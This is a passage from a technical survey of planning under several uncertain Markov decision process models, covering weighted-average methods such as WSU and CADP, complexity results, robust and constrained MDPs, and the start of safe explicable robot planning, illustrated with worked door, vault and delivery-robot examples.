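NP-hardness also requires the converse, that an average of 1 is possible only if the formula can be satisfied. This holds for stationary deterministic policies, because they give each variable a single value and their average reward is exactly the fraction of clauses satisfied. Brown claims the same for policies that depend on time, but the proof has a gap, because such a policy can answer "true" for a variable on the first step and "false" on the second. For example, a formula over five variables can require that among any three of them at least one is true and at least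 one is false. No assignment satisfies it, because three of the five variables must share a value. Yet a policy that always answers "true" on the first step and "false" on the second earns 1 in every model, because the clauses that require a true variable are satisfied on the first step and those that require a false one are satisfied on the second.

A small change repairs the construction. Give each variable three copies, one for each step, and let each clause use the copy that belongs to the step at which its model asks. Then add models that check whether the copies agree, with clauses such as "the first copy is false, or the second is true". These clauses involve only two copies, so their models spend the remaining step in an idle state. An average of 1 now requires consistent answers that satisfy the formula. Finding out whether a Markov policy can reach a given average is therefore NP-complete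 with only three steps. (The models start in different states. If they must share one, a fourth step is needed.)

Even approximating the best average well can be NP-hard. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to satisfy more than about 7/8 of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula, even when all of them can be satisfied at once. Brown derives the same limit for multi-model planning, but the derivation has the same gap for time-dependent policies, and adding copies changes the fraction of satisfied clauses. A construction in Steimle's thesis avoids the problem. It has one model per clause, and every model goes through the variables in the same order, so each variable has its own day. With equal weights, the average is again the fraction of satisfied clauses. The 7/8 limit therefore applies to Markov policies, although this argument needs as many days as there are variables.

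In all these constructions, each model is deterministic, so the problem is hard only because one policy must be used for all the models. But the number of models grows with the formula, so the proofs do not show that planning with two risk calculators is hard. If the policy may use memory, the general problem is PSPACE-hard. The proof is a similar reduction from logical formulas in which an opponent or chance sets some of the variables.

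### From averaged models to adjustable weights

The shortcut of solving the averaged model is called the *mean-value method*. It needs only one round of ordinary dynamic programming.

*Weight-Select-Update* (WSU), from Steimle's work, keeps a separate value for each state in each model. It works backwards from the last day. In state $s$ on day $t$, it picks the action with the highest

$$\sum_m \lambda_m\, q_{t,m}(s,a)$$

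where $q_{t,m}(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in model $m$ plus the expected value, in that model, of the actions already picked for later days. It then updates the value of $s$ in each model separately and moves back one day.

Keeping a separate value for each model is enough to solve the door problem. Suppose the robot has two days and WSU breaks ties by pushing. On the second day, pushing and pulling both average 0.5, so WSU pushes, which is worth 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2. On the first day, pushing again averages 0.5, while pulling is worth $0.9 \times 1$ in model 1 and 1 in model 2, an average of 0.95. WSU therefore pulls first and pushes second, which is optimal.

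WSU can still fail because it uses the original weights in every state, even though reaching a state may be evidence about the model. The following example adapts Steimle's counterexample to the same door. The robot starts in a hall, takes the lift or the stairs, and has one attempt at the door if it gets there. The lift reaches the door with probability 0.1 in model 1 and 0.9 in model 2. The stairs reach it with probability 0.1 in both. Model 1 has a weight of 0.8, and there is no discounting.

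| Route | Action at the door | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Pull | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Lift | Push | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Stairs | Pull | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Stairs | Push | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |

At the door, WSU compares 0.8 for pushing with 0.2 for pulling and picks "push". Both routes then give an average of 0.08, less than half the best possible average. But a robot that has arrived by lift is probably in model 2, because the probability of being in model 1 and reaching the door is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, while for model 2 it is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$.

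Su and Petrik's *coordinate ascent dynamic programming* (CADP) uses these joint probabilities as its weights. For each day, model and state, let

$$b_{t,m}(s) = \Pr(\text{model } m \text{ is true and } s_t = s)$$

under the current policy. CADP starts from any policy, such as the one WSU returns, and repeats two steps:

1. It works forwards from the first day to compute the weights $b_{t,m}(s)$ for the current policy.
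2. It works backwards from the last day as WSU does, but with $b_{t,m}(s)$ in place of $\lambda_m$.

CADP stops when the average value no longer rises. If WSU returned "lift, then push", CADP switches to "pull" under the new weights of 0.08 and 0.18 and reaches the optimum of 0.18.

No round of CADP can lower the average value on the models it plans with. When it revises the actions for day $t$, the weights come from the old policy on earlier days, and the values $q_{t,m}$ come from the new policy on later days. The weighted sum is therefore the exact effect of each action on $W$, given the policy's actions on the other days. Since $W$ is linear in the choices for one day, picking the best action in each state cannot reduce $W$. There are finitely many policies and each round before the last must improve the average, so CADP eventually stops.

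CADP may stop too early, however. Suppose WSU had broken the tie in favour of the stairs. A robot that takes the stairs is equally likely to reach the door in either model, so the weights at the door are 0.08 for model 1 and 0.02 for model 2, and "push" remains the better action. Changing only the route leaves the average at 0.08, and changing only the action at the door reduces it to 0.02. Raising it to 0.18 requires changing both at once, which CADP does not consider. This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, because the best action at the door does not depend on how the robot got there.

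One round of CADP takes time proportional to $T|S|^2|A|M$ for $T$ days and $M$ models, about as much as running value iteration separately in each model. The number of rounds could be exponential in the worst case.

### Exact methods

The planner can find an exact answer with the mixed integer program for deterministic policies, using separate yes-or-no variables for each day. The program uses a large constant to switch off the inequalities for rejected actions, and solvers work better when this constant is as small as possible. Steimle shows that, for each model, state and day, the constant can be set to the difference between the highest and lowest values that any action could lead to. The planner can compute both values in advance with ordinary dynamic programming.

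The program quickly becomes large. With 51 states, 5 actions, 50 days and 1,000 models, it has 12,750 yes-or-no unknowns and about 2.5 million state values. Steimle found even small random problems difficult to solve this way.

*Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that the models are linked only by the shared policy. The branch-and-bound method in Steimle's thesis first solves each model as an ordinary MDP with its own policy, which gives an upper bound on the average. It then requires the same action in every model for one state and day, solves the models again, and continues with further states and days. It can discard any partial policy whose upper bound is below the average of a complete policy already found. In the machine-maintenance tests, this method was significantly faster than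 one based on the mixed integer program.

The heart-disease problem was too large for Steimle's exact methods, so the case study uses WSU. One can still compare the resulting policy with the average of the models' separate optimal values, which no single policy can exceed. A policy close to that bound must be nearly optimal, but one far below it may be nearly optimal too, because the bound is calculated as if the doctor knew which model is true.

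### How CADP performs in experiments

Su and Petrik tested the methods on five problems. For each, they sampled one set of models for planning and another for testing, so that a policy could not score well merely by fitting the planning models. They weighted the planning models equally and started CADP from WSU's policy.

| Problem | States | Actions | Models for planning | Models for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
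| River swimming | 20 | 2 | 100 | 700 |
| Pest population | 51 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pest population, small | 51 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Inventory | 20 | 11 | 100 | 200 |
| HIV treatment | 4 | 3 | 50 | 50 |

The next table gives average returns on the test models over 50 days. For HIV treatment, the period is 15 days and the figures are in thousands. The last column gives the average for a planner who knows the true model. There may be no single policy that can reach this average.

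| Problem | CADP | WSU | Mean-value method | True model known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 204 | 203 | 201 | 210 |
| Pest population | −361 | −542 | −704 | −168 |
| Pest population, small | −1,067 | −1,915 | −2,147 | −882 |
| Inventory | 323 | 323 | 323 | 332 |
| HIV treatment | 42 | 42 | 42 | 53 |

CADP closes about 82% of the gap between WSU and a planner who knows the model on the small population problem, and about 48% on the large one. Its returns also vary less than WSU's, with a standard deviation of 1,986 compared with 3,119 on the small problem. Starting CADP from the mean-value policy or a random one made almost no difference on the small problem after the third round, so there at least it did not get stuck at a clearly worse local optimum.

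The other three problems show little or no gain. For inventory and HIV treatment, the averaged model matches CADP to the reported precision. Knowing the true model would raise the HIV figure from 42 to 53, so similarity between the models cannot fully explain the lack of gain there. The current state may reveal too little about which model is true for the adjusted weights to matter.

CADP is slower than the simpler methods, but it finished within 70 minutes on every problem:

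| Run time in minutes | CADP | WSU | Mean-value method |
|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Pest population | 69.66 | 33.65 | 27.60 |
| Pest population, small | 5.39 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Inventory | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| HIV treatment | 0.0053 | 0.0016 | 0.0002 |

Su and Petrik say their method takes 3 to 10 times as long as the mean-value method. The running times they report give ratios from about 2.5 on the large population problem to about 27 on HIV treatment, where the longer time is still only a third of a second. Since the mean-value policy and WSU's policy are by-products that take little extra computation, a planner loses little by computing all three policies and comparing their averages.

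### What a Markov policy gives up

The experiments also included methods whose policies depend on history. Two solvers for partially observable MDPs failed to finish within 900 minutes on three of the five problems, and did worse than CADP on the other two. MixTS, which repeatedly draws a model according to its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true, reached 327 on inventory, slightly better than CADP's 323, but did much worse on the other problems. All of these methods are approximate, so the results show that memory is hard to use well but don't rule out that it has value.

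Memory can greatly increase the average reward. In a small example from Steimle's thesis, the process passes through a different state in each of two models, then reaches a common state where the right action depends on the model. A policy that uses the earlier state to choose this action always earns 1. A Markov policy must choose the same action in both models at the common state, so its average is at most the larger of the two weights.

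If the choice recurs every day, the loss from using a Markov policy keeps growing. Suppose a robot starts at a gate, passes a sign on the second day and works in a workshop from the third day on. The sign is green in model 1 and red in model 2. In the workshop, the left machine earns 1 a day in model 1 and nothing in model 2, and the right machine does the reverse. With equal weights and no discounting, a robot that remembers the sign earns $T-2$ over $T$ days. Any Markov policy, randomised or not, averages 0.5 a day in the workshop and earns $(T-2)/2$ in total, which over 50 days is 24 instead of 48.

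The regret of every Markov policy here, relative to the best policy with memory, grows in proportion to the number of days. Su and Petrik prove that for some multi-model MDPs, no algorithm that returns a Markov policy can keep regret growing more slowly than the horizon. Methods that learn during a run can often achieve slower growth, because they make fewer mistakes as evidence accumulates. CADP cannot do so by finding a better Markov policy, since even the best one has regret that grows in proportion to the horizon.

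There are practical reasons to accept the restriction. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a history-dependent policy may have to track everything that has happened, which makes it hard to store and deploy. Steimle wants policies that doctors can turn into treatment guidelines based on what they know at a visit, such as the patient's current blood pressure. She also regards randomised treatment as unlikely to be ethical outside a clinical trial, so it helps that deterministic Markov policies are as good as randomised ones.

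Memory may also add little when one run provides weak evidence about which model is correct. Suppose one risk calculator gives a patient a 1% chance of a heart attack each year, another gives 2%, and both seem equally credible at first. After ten years without a heart attack, the probability that the second calculator is right has fallen only from 50% to about 47%. A doctor who ignored this evidence would lose almost nothing. On small random problems, Steimle found at most small differences between the best policies with memory and the best Markov policies.

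The workshop is different because the robot learns which model is correct from a single observation and then has many days to use that knowledge. Adding the colour of the sign to the state would remove the whole loss but double the number of workshop states. Su and Petrik suggest designing algorithms that add limited memory of this kind, which seems more promising than choosing between a policy with no memory and one with full memory.

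Recent theory also covers planners that track their belief about the model. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes a prior over the models and approximates, to any desired accuracy, the highest achievable probability of meeting a *parity objective*. Such an objective is a condition on the states that a run visits infinitely often. The proof is by induction on the number of models that the belief still allows, and relies on the fact that a ruled-out model never becomes possible again.

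## Planning for the worst of several models, with and without constraints

A planner may be unable to give the models probabilities, or may not accept a disaster in an unlikely model in exchange for a good result in a likely one. The planner can then judge each policy by its lowest value in any model and look for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m}\ V_m^\pi$$

Raskin and Sankur (2014) introduced problems of this kind in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. Their example is a treatment guideline that has to work for two populations of patients who respond differently, when doctors cannot tell which population a patient belongs to. The patient's population stays the same throughout the treatment, but doctors may learn more about it from the patient's reactions.

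Evidence can bring an agent close to certainty about which model is true without reaching it. Suppose a test is positive 60% of the time in model 1 and 40% of the time in model 2, and the agent must eventually choose between two treatments, one right for each model. If it can repeat the test without penalty, it can make its probability of choosing correctly as close to 1 as it likes, but never exactly 1. Raskin and Sankur show that memory of order $\frac{1}{\eta^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ is enough to keep the error probability at or below $\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the smallest positive difference between the two models' probabilities. Halving this difference makes the bound four times as large.

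They also give polynomial-time algorithms for deciding whether a policy can reach a target with probability 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in both models. The problem becomes NP-hard when the policy must achieve particular probabilities, such as 0.8 in one model and 0.7 in the other, even if no run in either model returns to a state it has left. The corresponding problem with two targets in a single model of this kind can be solved in polynomial time.

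### How hard the worst case is

Bovy and colleagues study problems with a fixed number of steps and ask whether any policy has at least a given value in every model. The difficulty depends on which policies the planner may use. (The size of a problem here includes the number of steps itself, so a polynomial-time algorithm may take longer when there are more steps.)

| Policies allowed | One model | Several models, worst case |
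|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Randomised Markov | Polynomial time | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |
| Deterministic Markov | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

With one model, some deterministic Markov policy is optimal among all policies, so the best achievable value is the same in all three rows. With several models, it can differ from row to row.

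*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard for deterministic Markov policies. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For example, a policy might assign each number as a cost to either model 1 or model 2. Its worst-case cost is lowest when the two totals are equal. A randomised policy can avoid this particular difficulty by assigning each number to either model with probability one half.

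When policies may depend on history, a computer needs only polynomial memory to solve the problem, though it may need exponential time. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, even for agents that observe only part of the state. They also show that with $n$ models, the planner needs a lottery over at most $n$ deterministic policies. Each policy corresponds to a point whose $n$ coordinates are its values in the $n$ models, and a lottery gives a weighted average of such points. In the example of the door that opens only one way, the lottery is over two policies, "push, then pull" and "pull, then push".

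With history-dependent policies, the worst case is also closely related to the weighted average of the previous section:

$$\max_\pi \min_m V_m^\pi = \min_{\lambda} \max_\pi \sum_m \lambda_m V_m^\pi$$

The right side minimizes the best average over the model weights. For the door, a weight of 0.8 on model 1 gives a best average of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$. Equal weights give 0.95, which is the lowest best average and also the best worst-case value. The equation relies on lotteries, so it can fail for Markov policies. An agent that draws a Markov policy at random has to remember which one it drew, so its overall behaviour is not Markov.

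Suppose a robot tries to open a vault by pressing two buttons in sequence, each either A or B, and gets no feedback until after the second press. In model 1, the vault opens if both presses are A. In model 2, it opens if the first press is B, and in model 3, if the second press is B. A robot with memory can toss a coin to choose between "A, A" and "B, B", which opens the vault with probability 0.5 in every model.

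A robot without memory must choose the two presses independently. If it presses A with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second time, it opens the vault with probability $pq$ in model 1, $1-p$ in model 2 and $1-q$ in model 3. The best choice is $p = q$ with $p^2 = 1-p$, so $p = (\sqrt5-1)/2 \approx 0.618$, and the vault opens with probability 0.382 in every model.

The best probability is irrational even though the problem contains only whole numbers, so no table of fractions can describe the best policy exactly. The *existential theory of the reals* is the class of problems that can be reduced to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class contains NP and is contained in PSPACE. Finding a randomised Markov policy belongs to it because the action probabilities can be the unknowns in such a system.

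To prove that the problem is as hard as any in the class, Bovy and colleagues start from games in which two team members play against an opponent without coordinating their random choices. Each step of the process represents one team member, and each model represents a move by the opponent. The vault's state is hidden, but in an MDP the agent sees the state it reaches and could sometimes infer its first action from it. The proof prevents this by adding models that label the states differently.

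More memory can make planning easier. For processes that the agent cannot observe, Bovy and colleagues show that the problem is merely NP-complete when the agent has at least as many memory states as there are models, which lets it remember the outcome of the lottery. If the number of memory states is only guaranteed to be at least 90% of the number of models, the problem is again complete for the existential theory of the reals.

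### Robust MDPs and rectangularity

Data often give a range for each transition probability instead of a short list of models. A *robust MDP* has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities, usually infinite, and a policy's value is its worst value over the set. With a short list, the planner can find this worst value by evaluating the policy in every model. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that for general infinite sets, even finding the worst value of a single policy is NP-hard.

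In 2005, Iyengar, and also Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that dynamic programming works if the set is *rectangular*. In the strictest version, each pair of state and action has its own set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible transition probabilities, and the worst case may combine any choice for one pair with any choice for another. The highest worst-case value then satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

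$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \right\}$$

The planner can use value iteration with one extra minimisation for each action, and some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary. With 5,000 states, 10 actions and two possibilities for each state-action pair, the set contains $2^{50{,}000}$ models, but each round of value iteration computes only 100,000 expected values.

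Wiesemann and colleagues weakened this assumption so that the worst case is a separate choice for each state, while the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state may depend on each other. The equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(a|s) \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|a)\,V(s') \right\}$$

One can think of an adversary who knows the action probabilities but must choose the transition probabilities before the agent draws its action, so randomising can help. Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the minimal assumption under which dynamic programming works.

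Rectangularity makes planning easier by adding models that nobody considered plausible. At the door, pushing works in model 1 and fails in model 2, and pulling does the reverse. If the worst case is chosen separately for each action, it can combine the failed push of model 2 with the failed pull of model 1. The door then never opens, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

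If the worst case is a choice for each state, exactly one of the two actions works. With $p$ as the probability of pushing, the value of the closed door satisfies

$$V = \max_p\ \min\{\,p + 0.9(1-p)V,\ \ (1-p) + 0.9\,pV\,\}$$

The best choice is $p = 0.5$, which gives 0.909, still below the true optimum of 0.95, although the models differ in only one state. The equation uses the same value for the closed door before and after a failed push, as if the adversary could choose again each day, so a failed push does not imply that pulling will work. Raskin and Sankur describe such independence as a simplifying assumption that gives only pessimistic guarantees, because it ignores what the agent learns.

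(Results for this weaker form of rectangularity usually assume that the set is convex, so it would also contain the averaged door of the previous section. Every policy earns 0.909 there, so 0.909 would be the true optimum for the convex set.)

The loss grows when the same uncertainty affects many states. Suppose the robot must pass ten doors in a row, all of which open the same way, and earns 1 for opening the last. A robot that learns from the first door loses at most one day, so its best worst-case value is $0.95 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.368$. Under the rectangular equation, the robot tosses a fair coin each day at every door, even if the first nine doors all opened when it pushed. This policy earns about 0.149 in both models, so the low value is not just a pessimistic forecast.

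### Limits that must hold in every model

A *robust constrained MDP* adds budgets that a policy must meet in every model. With one cost and a budget $d$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_m V_{r,m}^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_m V_{c,m}^\pi \le d$$

The model with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost. Suppose the delivery robot's short route brings a reward of 8 and causes 1 unit of damage in model 1, but brings 10 and causes 2 in model 2. The long route brings 6 and causes no damage in either. If $x$ is the discounted count of short deliveries, the guaranteed reward is $60 + 2x$, from model 1, and the highest expected damage is $2x$, from model 2. With a damage budget of 4, the best choice is $x = 2$, which guarantees a reward of 64 and expected damage of at most 4. Neither model gives both of these values, since the reward and damage are 64 and 2 in model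 1, and 68 and 4 in model 2.

This example remains a linear program because the models share their transition probabilities. When these differ, the Lagrangian method is harder to use because fixing the multiplier no longer leaves an ordinary MDP, as the door example showed. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual proof of strong duality also fails. Reward and cost may have different worst-case models, so the Lagrangian is no longer linear in a single occupancy measure.

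Whether strong duality holds depends on which policies are allowed. If the agent can choose a policy at random at the start and remember which one it chose, the reward and cost in each model are weighted averages of the policies' rewards and costs in that model. The worst-case reward of the random choice is therefore at least the weighted average of the policies' worst-case rewards, and its worst-case cost is at most the weighted average of their worst-case costs. If there are also finitely many models and some policy is strictly within every budget, strong duality follows from standard results in convex optimisation.

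For Markov policies there can be a gap. Suppose the robot has two days to open the door, and the planner maximises its value in model 1 while requiring at least 0.95 in model 2. A Markov policy pushes with probability $x$ on the first day and $y$ on the second, if the door is still closed. Its values are

$$V_1 = x + 0.9(1-x)y, \qquad V_2 = (1-x) + 0.9\,x(1-y)$$

The best Markov policy that meets the requirement pushes with probability 0.05 on the first day and always pushes on the second, which gives $V_1 = 0.905$. The lowest Lagrangian bound is 0.95. At a multiplier of 1, "push, then pull" and "pull, then push" both reach this bound, but the first has a value of only 0.9 in model 2, and the second only 0.9 in model 1. Choosing between them by a coin toss gives a value of 0.95 in both models, but the robot must remember the result.

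This dependence on the policy class helps explain why papers disagree about strong duality. According to *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), strong duality generally fails in robust constrained problems, although a 2022 primal-dual algorithm assumed it. The paper cites Ghosh's 2024 observation that the standard proof does not carry over to these problems, and another 2024 paper that proves strong duality for a different set of policies.

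Even if strong duality holds, finding the best policy at a fixed multiplier can be hard. A common method, *policy gradient*, repeatedly makes small changes to the action probabilities in the direction that improves the objective fastest. Kitamura and colleagues give an example with two models in which this fails. Starting from a policy that always takes one action, a small shift towards the other action improves the objective in model 1 but increases the constrained cost in model 2. The two effects cancel, so the method stops, although always taking the other action would be better. A slight change to the example makes the starting policy strictly better than all policies near it.

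### Searching over a threshold instead of a price

The *epigraph form* avoids adding reward and cost together. The planner sets a target $y$ for the worst-case reward and treats it as another constraint. The largest violation of a policy is

$$\Delta_y(\pi) = \max\left\{\, y - \min_m V_{r,m}^\pi,\ \ \max_m V_{c,m}^\pi - d \,\right\}$$

If some policy has a largest violation of 0 or less, the target is achievable within the budget. The best guaranteed reward is therefore the highest target for which such a policy exists. Kitamura and colleagues turned this into an algorithm with two loops. (They minimise costs, so the signs here are reversed.)

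1. The outer loop picks the middle of the range that could still contain the best target.
2. The inner loop looks for the policy with the smallest $\Delta_y$. At each update, it finds the most violated constraint and the model in which that violation is worst, and changes the policy to reduce it.
3. If the remaining violation is positive, the target was too high, and the outer loop tries a lower one. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

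For the delivery robot with two models, the largest violation is the greater of $y - 60 - 2x$ and $2x - 4$. Its smallest possible value is $(y-64)/2$ for the targets tried here. Starting with a range from 60 to 100, the planner tries targets of 80, 70 and 65, which give smallest values of 8, 3 and 0.5. A target of 62.5 gives −0.75, so it is achievable. The search converges to 64. At that target, $x = 2$ is the only choice without a violation, so the tie that occurs at the best penalty does not arise.

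Kitamura and colleagues tested the epigraph method on three groups of random problems with five constraints. The problems in the first group had five models each, those in the second had a rectangular set around a single model, and those in the third had a single model, making them ordinary CMDPs. On average over ten random seeds, the method quickly found low-cost policies that met the constraints in all three. A standard Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy for the rectangular sets. Averaging the action probabilities of its successive policies failed for the problems with five models.

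The third group allows the strongest check because linear programming gives its exact optimum, and the epigraph method came close to it. For the robust problems, the experiment compares the methods only with each other and with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, so the results do not show how far any method was from the best policy.

The paper originally guaranteed a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after a number of evaluations that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$. A later erratum withdraws this guarantee. The outer search is sound if the inner loop finds the true minimum, but the proof that it does is wrong because it assumes that an adversary gains nothing from choosing averages of its options. This assumption can fail with only two options, −1 and 1. Suppose the adversary chooses one of them, and an opponent who sees the choice multiplies it by any number between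 −1 and 1 to make the product as large as possible. The opponent can always get 1, but if the adversary can choose the average, 0, the product is always 0.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem goes beyond the proof, using an example with two models and no constraints in which a similar descent method gets stuck. A robot moves between two rooms and receives a penalty of 1 whenever it uses a passage between them. Its home room is room 1 in model 1 and room 2 in model 2. Action A takes the robot to its home room without a penalty, or keeps it there. Action B takes it out of its home room through the passage, or keeps it in the other room if it is already there.

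The robot starts in each room with probability 0.45 and in the passage with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. "Always A" has a worst-case expected cost of 0.1, and "always B" has 0.505. However, a small step from "always B" towards "always A" increases the cost. If the robot takes A with probability 0.1 in both rooms, it repeatedly goes home at no cost and then incurs a cost to leave, which raises its expected cost to about 1.11 in both models. With only one model, the robot could improve on "always B" by taking A more often in the home room alone, but with two models, a change that lowers the cost in one raises it in the other.

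The general problem probably has no efficient algorithm. The 2026 paper proves that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy for a finite list of models is NP-hard. With costs between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost lies between 0 and 10, and even coming within 3.6 of the optimum is NP-hard. Constraints also remove much of the benefit of rectangularity. Even when the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action, deciding whether any stationary policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard, because each cost can have its own worst-case model.

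Descent methods have guarantees in some cases, provided the process can start in every state. One sufficient condition is that every policy has only one worst-case set of transition probabilities. Another is that, among each policy's worst-case models, one is worst for every state and action at once. Robust MDPs without constraints satisfy the second condition if the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action. For the weaker form of rectangularity, it is still unknown whether descent always finds the optimum, although dynamic programming solves those problems efficiently.

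### Is planning for the worst case too cautious?

Su and Petrik report that rectangular robust MDPs tend to produce overly conservative policies, with poor returns when the errors in the model are small. This criticism combines two objections, that the worst model has too much influence and that rectangularity creates a worst case that is not among the plausible models. The example of the door that never opens supports only the second, since a planner who considers the two actual models can guarantee 0.95.

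Brice and colleagues likewise argue that letting the model change at each step can be unnecessarily conservative when the true model is fixed. Planning with a list of fixed models avoids this, but solving the problem exactly is PSPACE-complete. They present an algorithm that significantly outperforms the only earlier one on standard test problems. Its running time is still exponential in the worst case, so whether it is practical for a given task depends on the horizon and the number of states.

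A simpler remedy is to make the set of models smaller. Suppose the right action opens the door with probability 0.6 each day and the wrong one with probability 0.4. If we combine the worst case for each action, the door now opens with probability 0.4 whatever the robot does, and the value is $0.4/0.46 \approx 0.870$ instead of 0. Choosing the action by a daily coin toss guarantees 0.909 in the two actual models, so rectangularity lowers the guaranteed value much less than before. However, a small set may leave out the true model, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

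The planner can also limit the total deviation over all states and actions. The worst case then cannot be extreme everywhere at once, but the set of models is no longer rectangular. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the known hardness proof does not apply to small sets of this kind, because that proof needs models that differ greatly from each other. The paper compares small sets to packing problems with a single, small budget, which are much easier than general packing problems. This argument is a good reason to look for efficient methods, but it does not show that the problem is easy.

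Minimising the worst-case regret addresses the complaint about influence. Suppose the best possible value is 10 in a harsh model and 100 in a mild one. One policy has values of 10 and 20 in these models, and another has 9 and 95. The first policy is better by the worst-case criterion, because its lowest value is 10 rather than 9. But its regrets are 0 and 80, while the second policy's are 1 and 5, so the second is better by the regret criterion, and most people would probably choose it too.

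Regret is harder to compute, however. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the smallest achievable worst-case regret is NP-hard and coNP-hard, even when the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action. Under the same assumption, a robust form of value iteration is enough to maximise the worst-case value. Regret is also a poor replacement for a safety limit. If the best policy for some model causes 50 units of damage there, a policy that causes 51 has a regret of only 1, but that damage may still be unacceptable.

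Tail-risk criteria lie between the average and the worst case. Suppose there are 100 equally likely models. One policy has a value of 90 in 99 of them and 0 in the last, and another has a value of 20 in all of them. The second policy is better under the worst-case criterion. The first is better under a tail-risk criterion that averages each policy's worst five models, because its average is $(4 \times 90 + 0)/5 = 72$ and the second's is 20. The related percentile criterion maximises the value that a policy reaches with a given probability, such as 95%.

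These criteria require a probability for each model, and Brice and colleagues note that there may be no defensible way to choose the probabilities. Somebody must also decide how much of the tail matters, which is fairly easy if a value of 0 means a lost day's income and much harder if it means an injured patient. Su and Petrik add that nearly all such criteria lead to intractable optimisation problems.

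If a rectangular set contains every plausible model, a policy that meets a safety budget throughout the set also meets it in each of those models. The extra caution can only lead the planner to reject acceptable policies. For example, if the planner requires a value of at least 0.9 in every model of the door and lets the worst case differ by action, they will conclude that no policy is good enough. Before accepting this answer, they can test candidate policies in the original models. Evaluating "toss a coin, then alternate" takes one short calculation per model and gives 0.95 in both.

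## Safe explicable planning: the objective in one model, the safety bound in another

Worst-case planning treats every model as possibly true. Two models also matter when the robot knows which is true but a person watching it believes the other. The person's mistaken model helps predict which actions will surprise them, though it is useless for predicting what will happen.

*Explicable planning* looks for behaviour that matches what an observer expects. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues developed it in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015). They were concerned that robots that people can't understand increase those people's mental load and may even endanger them. They label each action with the tasks it appears to serve, then use a plan's labels to give it an explicability score between 0 and 1. Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues, in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing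 Distance from Expected Behavior*, instead measure how far a plan is from the one the observer expects.

### Why a weight gives no safety bound

Early explicable planners minimised a weighted sum of a plan's cost and its distance from the expected plan. Hanni and colleagues object that the two quantities have different scales and that the sum does not limit how much the robot may lose in its own model. In their example, a robot can hand a box to a person at a workbench in one of two places. Location A is close to the person, but the robot might knock over a cup there, while location B is farther away. The robot should use A, as the person expects, if the cup is empty. But a spill could cause an electric shock if the cup holds water, so the robot should then use B, even though the person may not have noticed the water.

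Suppose a delivery is worth 100 in the robot's model and a spill subtracts 1,000. With a full cup, A leads to a spill with probability 0.05, so A is worth 50 and B is worth 100. In the person's model, A is worth 100 and B is worth 60. If the robot adds the two values with equal weight, it chooses B, by 160 to 150. But if the person minds the distance more, so that B is worth only 40 to her, the robot chooses A, by 150 to 140, even though the water is just as dangerous as before.

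With a safety bound, the robot must instead keep at least 90% of the best value in its own model. When the cup is full, location A falls below this bound, however much the person would like the box there. When the cup is empty, A is worth 100 in both models, and the robot uses it.

The robot could also explain itself. A person who hears that the cup is full will probably expect the box at B. Explaining is less practical for a rover on Mars or a robot in a collapsed building, where communication may be limited. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that chooses between changing its plan and correcting the person's model. It minimises the number of corrections plus $\alpha$ times the extra cost of the plan. Suppose an explanation requires three corrections and the cost of an explicable plan is 5 units higher than that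 of the best plan. At $\alpha = 1$ the planner explains, because 3 is less than 5. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it changes the plan, because 2.5 is less than 3. Here too $\alpha$ is a weight, so it does not bound the loss either.

### The definition

Let $V_R^\pi(s)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in the robot's model, and $V_H^\pi(s)$ its value in the person's model. The models share their states and actions but may have different transition probabilities, rewards and discount factors. *Safe explicable planning* is the problem

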